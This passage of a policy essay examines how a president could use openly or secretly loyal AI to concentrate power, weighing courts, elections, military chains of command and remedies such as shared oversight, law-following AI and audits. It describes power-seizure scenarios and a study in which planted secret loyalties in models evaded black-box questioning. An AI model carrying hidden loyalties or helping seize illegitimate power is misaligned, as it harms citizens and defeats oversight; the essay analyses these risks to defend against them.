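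Courts and elections would remain. Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic before they took full effect. If a model cancelled all 50,000 passports in an afternoon, a judge could not act in time to prevent it, but she could order the government to restore them, which the same model could do just as quickly. An arrest or an air strike is harder to undo. American states and counties run elections, so a president who lost would need far more than an obedient federal workforce to stay in office.

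However, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that democracies now decline more often because leaders gradually expand their powers than because of coups. In such a decline, courts and elections may weaken before anyone needs them to stop a seizure of power. Rozenshtein worries particularly about a president flooding social media with AI-written messages tailored to each voter. American law on the government's own speech does little to prevent this.

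A stronger objection is that physical force needs people. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many in AI safety suggest. Drones need fuel, repairs and ammunition, all of which people currently provide. But Steckler is writing about AI systems that rebel on their own. Unlike a rogue AI, a president, or a general acting for him, starts with legal command of the armed forces.

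A leader also doesn't need machines to replace the whole army. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, another Forethought publication, argues that the risk depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. His example is the Air Force's plan for one crewed aircraft to direct a handful of drones, each taking the place of a pilot who could have questioned an order.

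People who stay in the chain may not have time to object. The leaders of the 18th Airborne Corps's project hope to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. In a cell of 20 people doing nothing else, each would have to make a decision every 72 seconds. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes people who have to approve a thousand targets in a day as "rubber-stamping". *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns that, over time, officers who keep deferring to AI may fail to develop the judgement to challenge it. It also raises the concern that if everyone uses the same model, nobody will be able to see what it misses.

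The hardest objection is that if the government keeps its distance from AI firms, the people who run them may be accountable to nobody. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this could happen without any plot, as governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations and political power passes to whoever controls it. It also describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's newest model. Voters didn't elect these people, as the Pentagon said of Dario Amodei, and can't remove them.

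This is a good argument against leaving the companies alone, but a much weaker one for bringing executives and the president's staff closer together, because that would combine the government's legal powers with the companies' technical ones. Officials can supervise a company without becoming its partners, as bank inspectors do. Some of the supervision would have to come from outside the executive branch, since a president who alone supervised the strongest models could use them himself.

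### What each remedy would block

Shared oversight would be the most effective check on exclusive access to advanced AI. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share their most powerful systems with several independent parties and that governments supervise developers more closely. A simple version would record who uses a company's strongest unreleased models and for what, and let people outside both the company's management and the White House read the records. O'Keefe and his co-authors also suggest that Congress and the courts may need better AI of their own. The voluntary review of June 2026 provides only part of this oversight, because Congress can't read the framework that governs it.

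Rules on what military models may refuse would be most effective against openly loyal AI. The leading proposal is "law-following AI", from O'Keefe and colleagues. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) proposes that AI agents refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. Such a model might protect the 50,000 passport holders better than the clerks would have, because fear of losing a job would not influence it.

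*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic trains Claude to hold. It says Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplied to the military, as the company confirmed to TIME. Anthropic's two limits on military use were only terms of use, so enforcing them depended on the company finding out about violations, whereas a trained refusal is built into the model. The Pentagon, however, has asked for "minimal refusal rates".

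Commanders have a serious reason to dislike refusals: a model that stalls in battle can get soldiers killed, and an enemy who knows the rules may learn to trigger them. A narrow published rule would reduce both risks. For example, a model could refuse to act against Americans inside the United States when a court has forbidden it. A foreign army would learn almost nothing useful from that rule. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as illegal. If the model follows the opinion of the president's own lawyers, the rule would not have stopped the passport order.

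Independent audits address hidden loyalties in AI, so they would do little about AI that is openly loyal. Their value depends on how much the auditors can see. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty in test models. Questioning the finished models mostly missed it, while checks of the training data found it. Military buyers should therefore want the right to inspect how a supplier made its model, not only to test the finished product.

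Torges explains why governments may adopt these remedies unevenly. He borrows three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons. The first uses codes and secure equipment to make sure that an order is genuine. The second divides the force, which limits the damage if someone takes over one part of it. The third checks the order itself, by requiring a second person's agreement or allowing subordinates to refuse an illegal order. A commander has good reason to want the first two because they protect his own control. He has much less reason to accept a check on his own orders, but only that third kind would have helped the passport holders.

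Outside pressure could help keep armed forces under human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that rival countries might each insist on this from the other, since it could make both safer. Rozenshtein expects US presidents to veto limits on their own power, and notes that both parties like presidential power while they hold it. Congress could make a veto harder by putting a limit in the annual defence authorisation act, because the president would have to reject the whole act to block it. Congress has used the act to change Pentagon buying rules before, as it did for prototypes in 2016.
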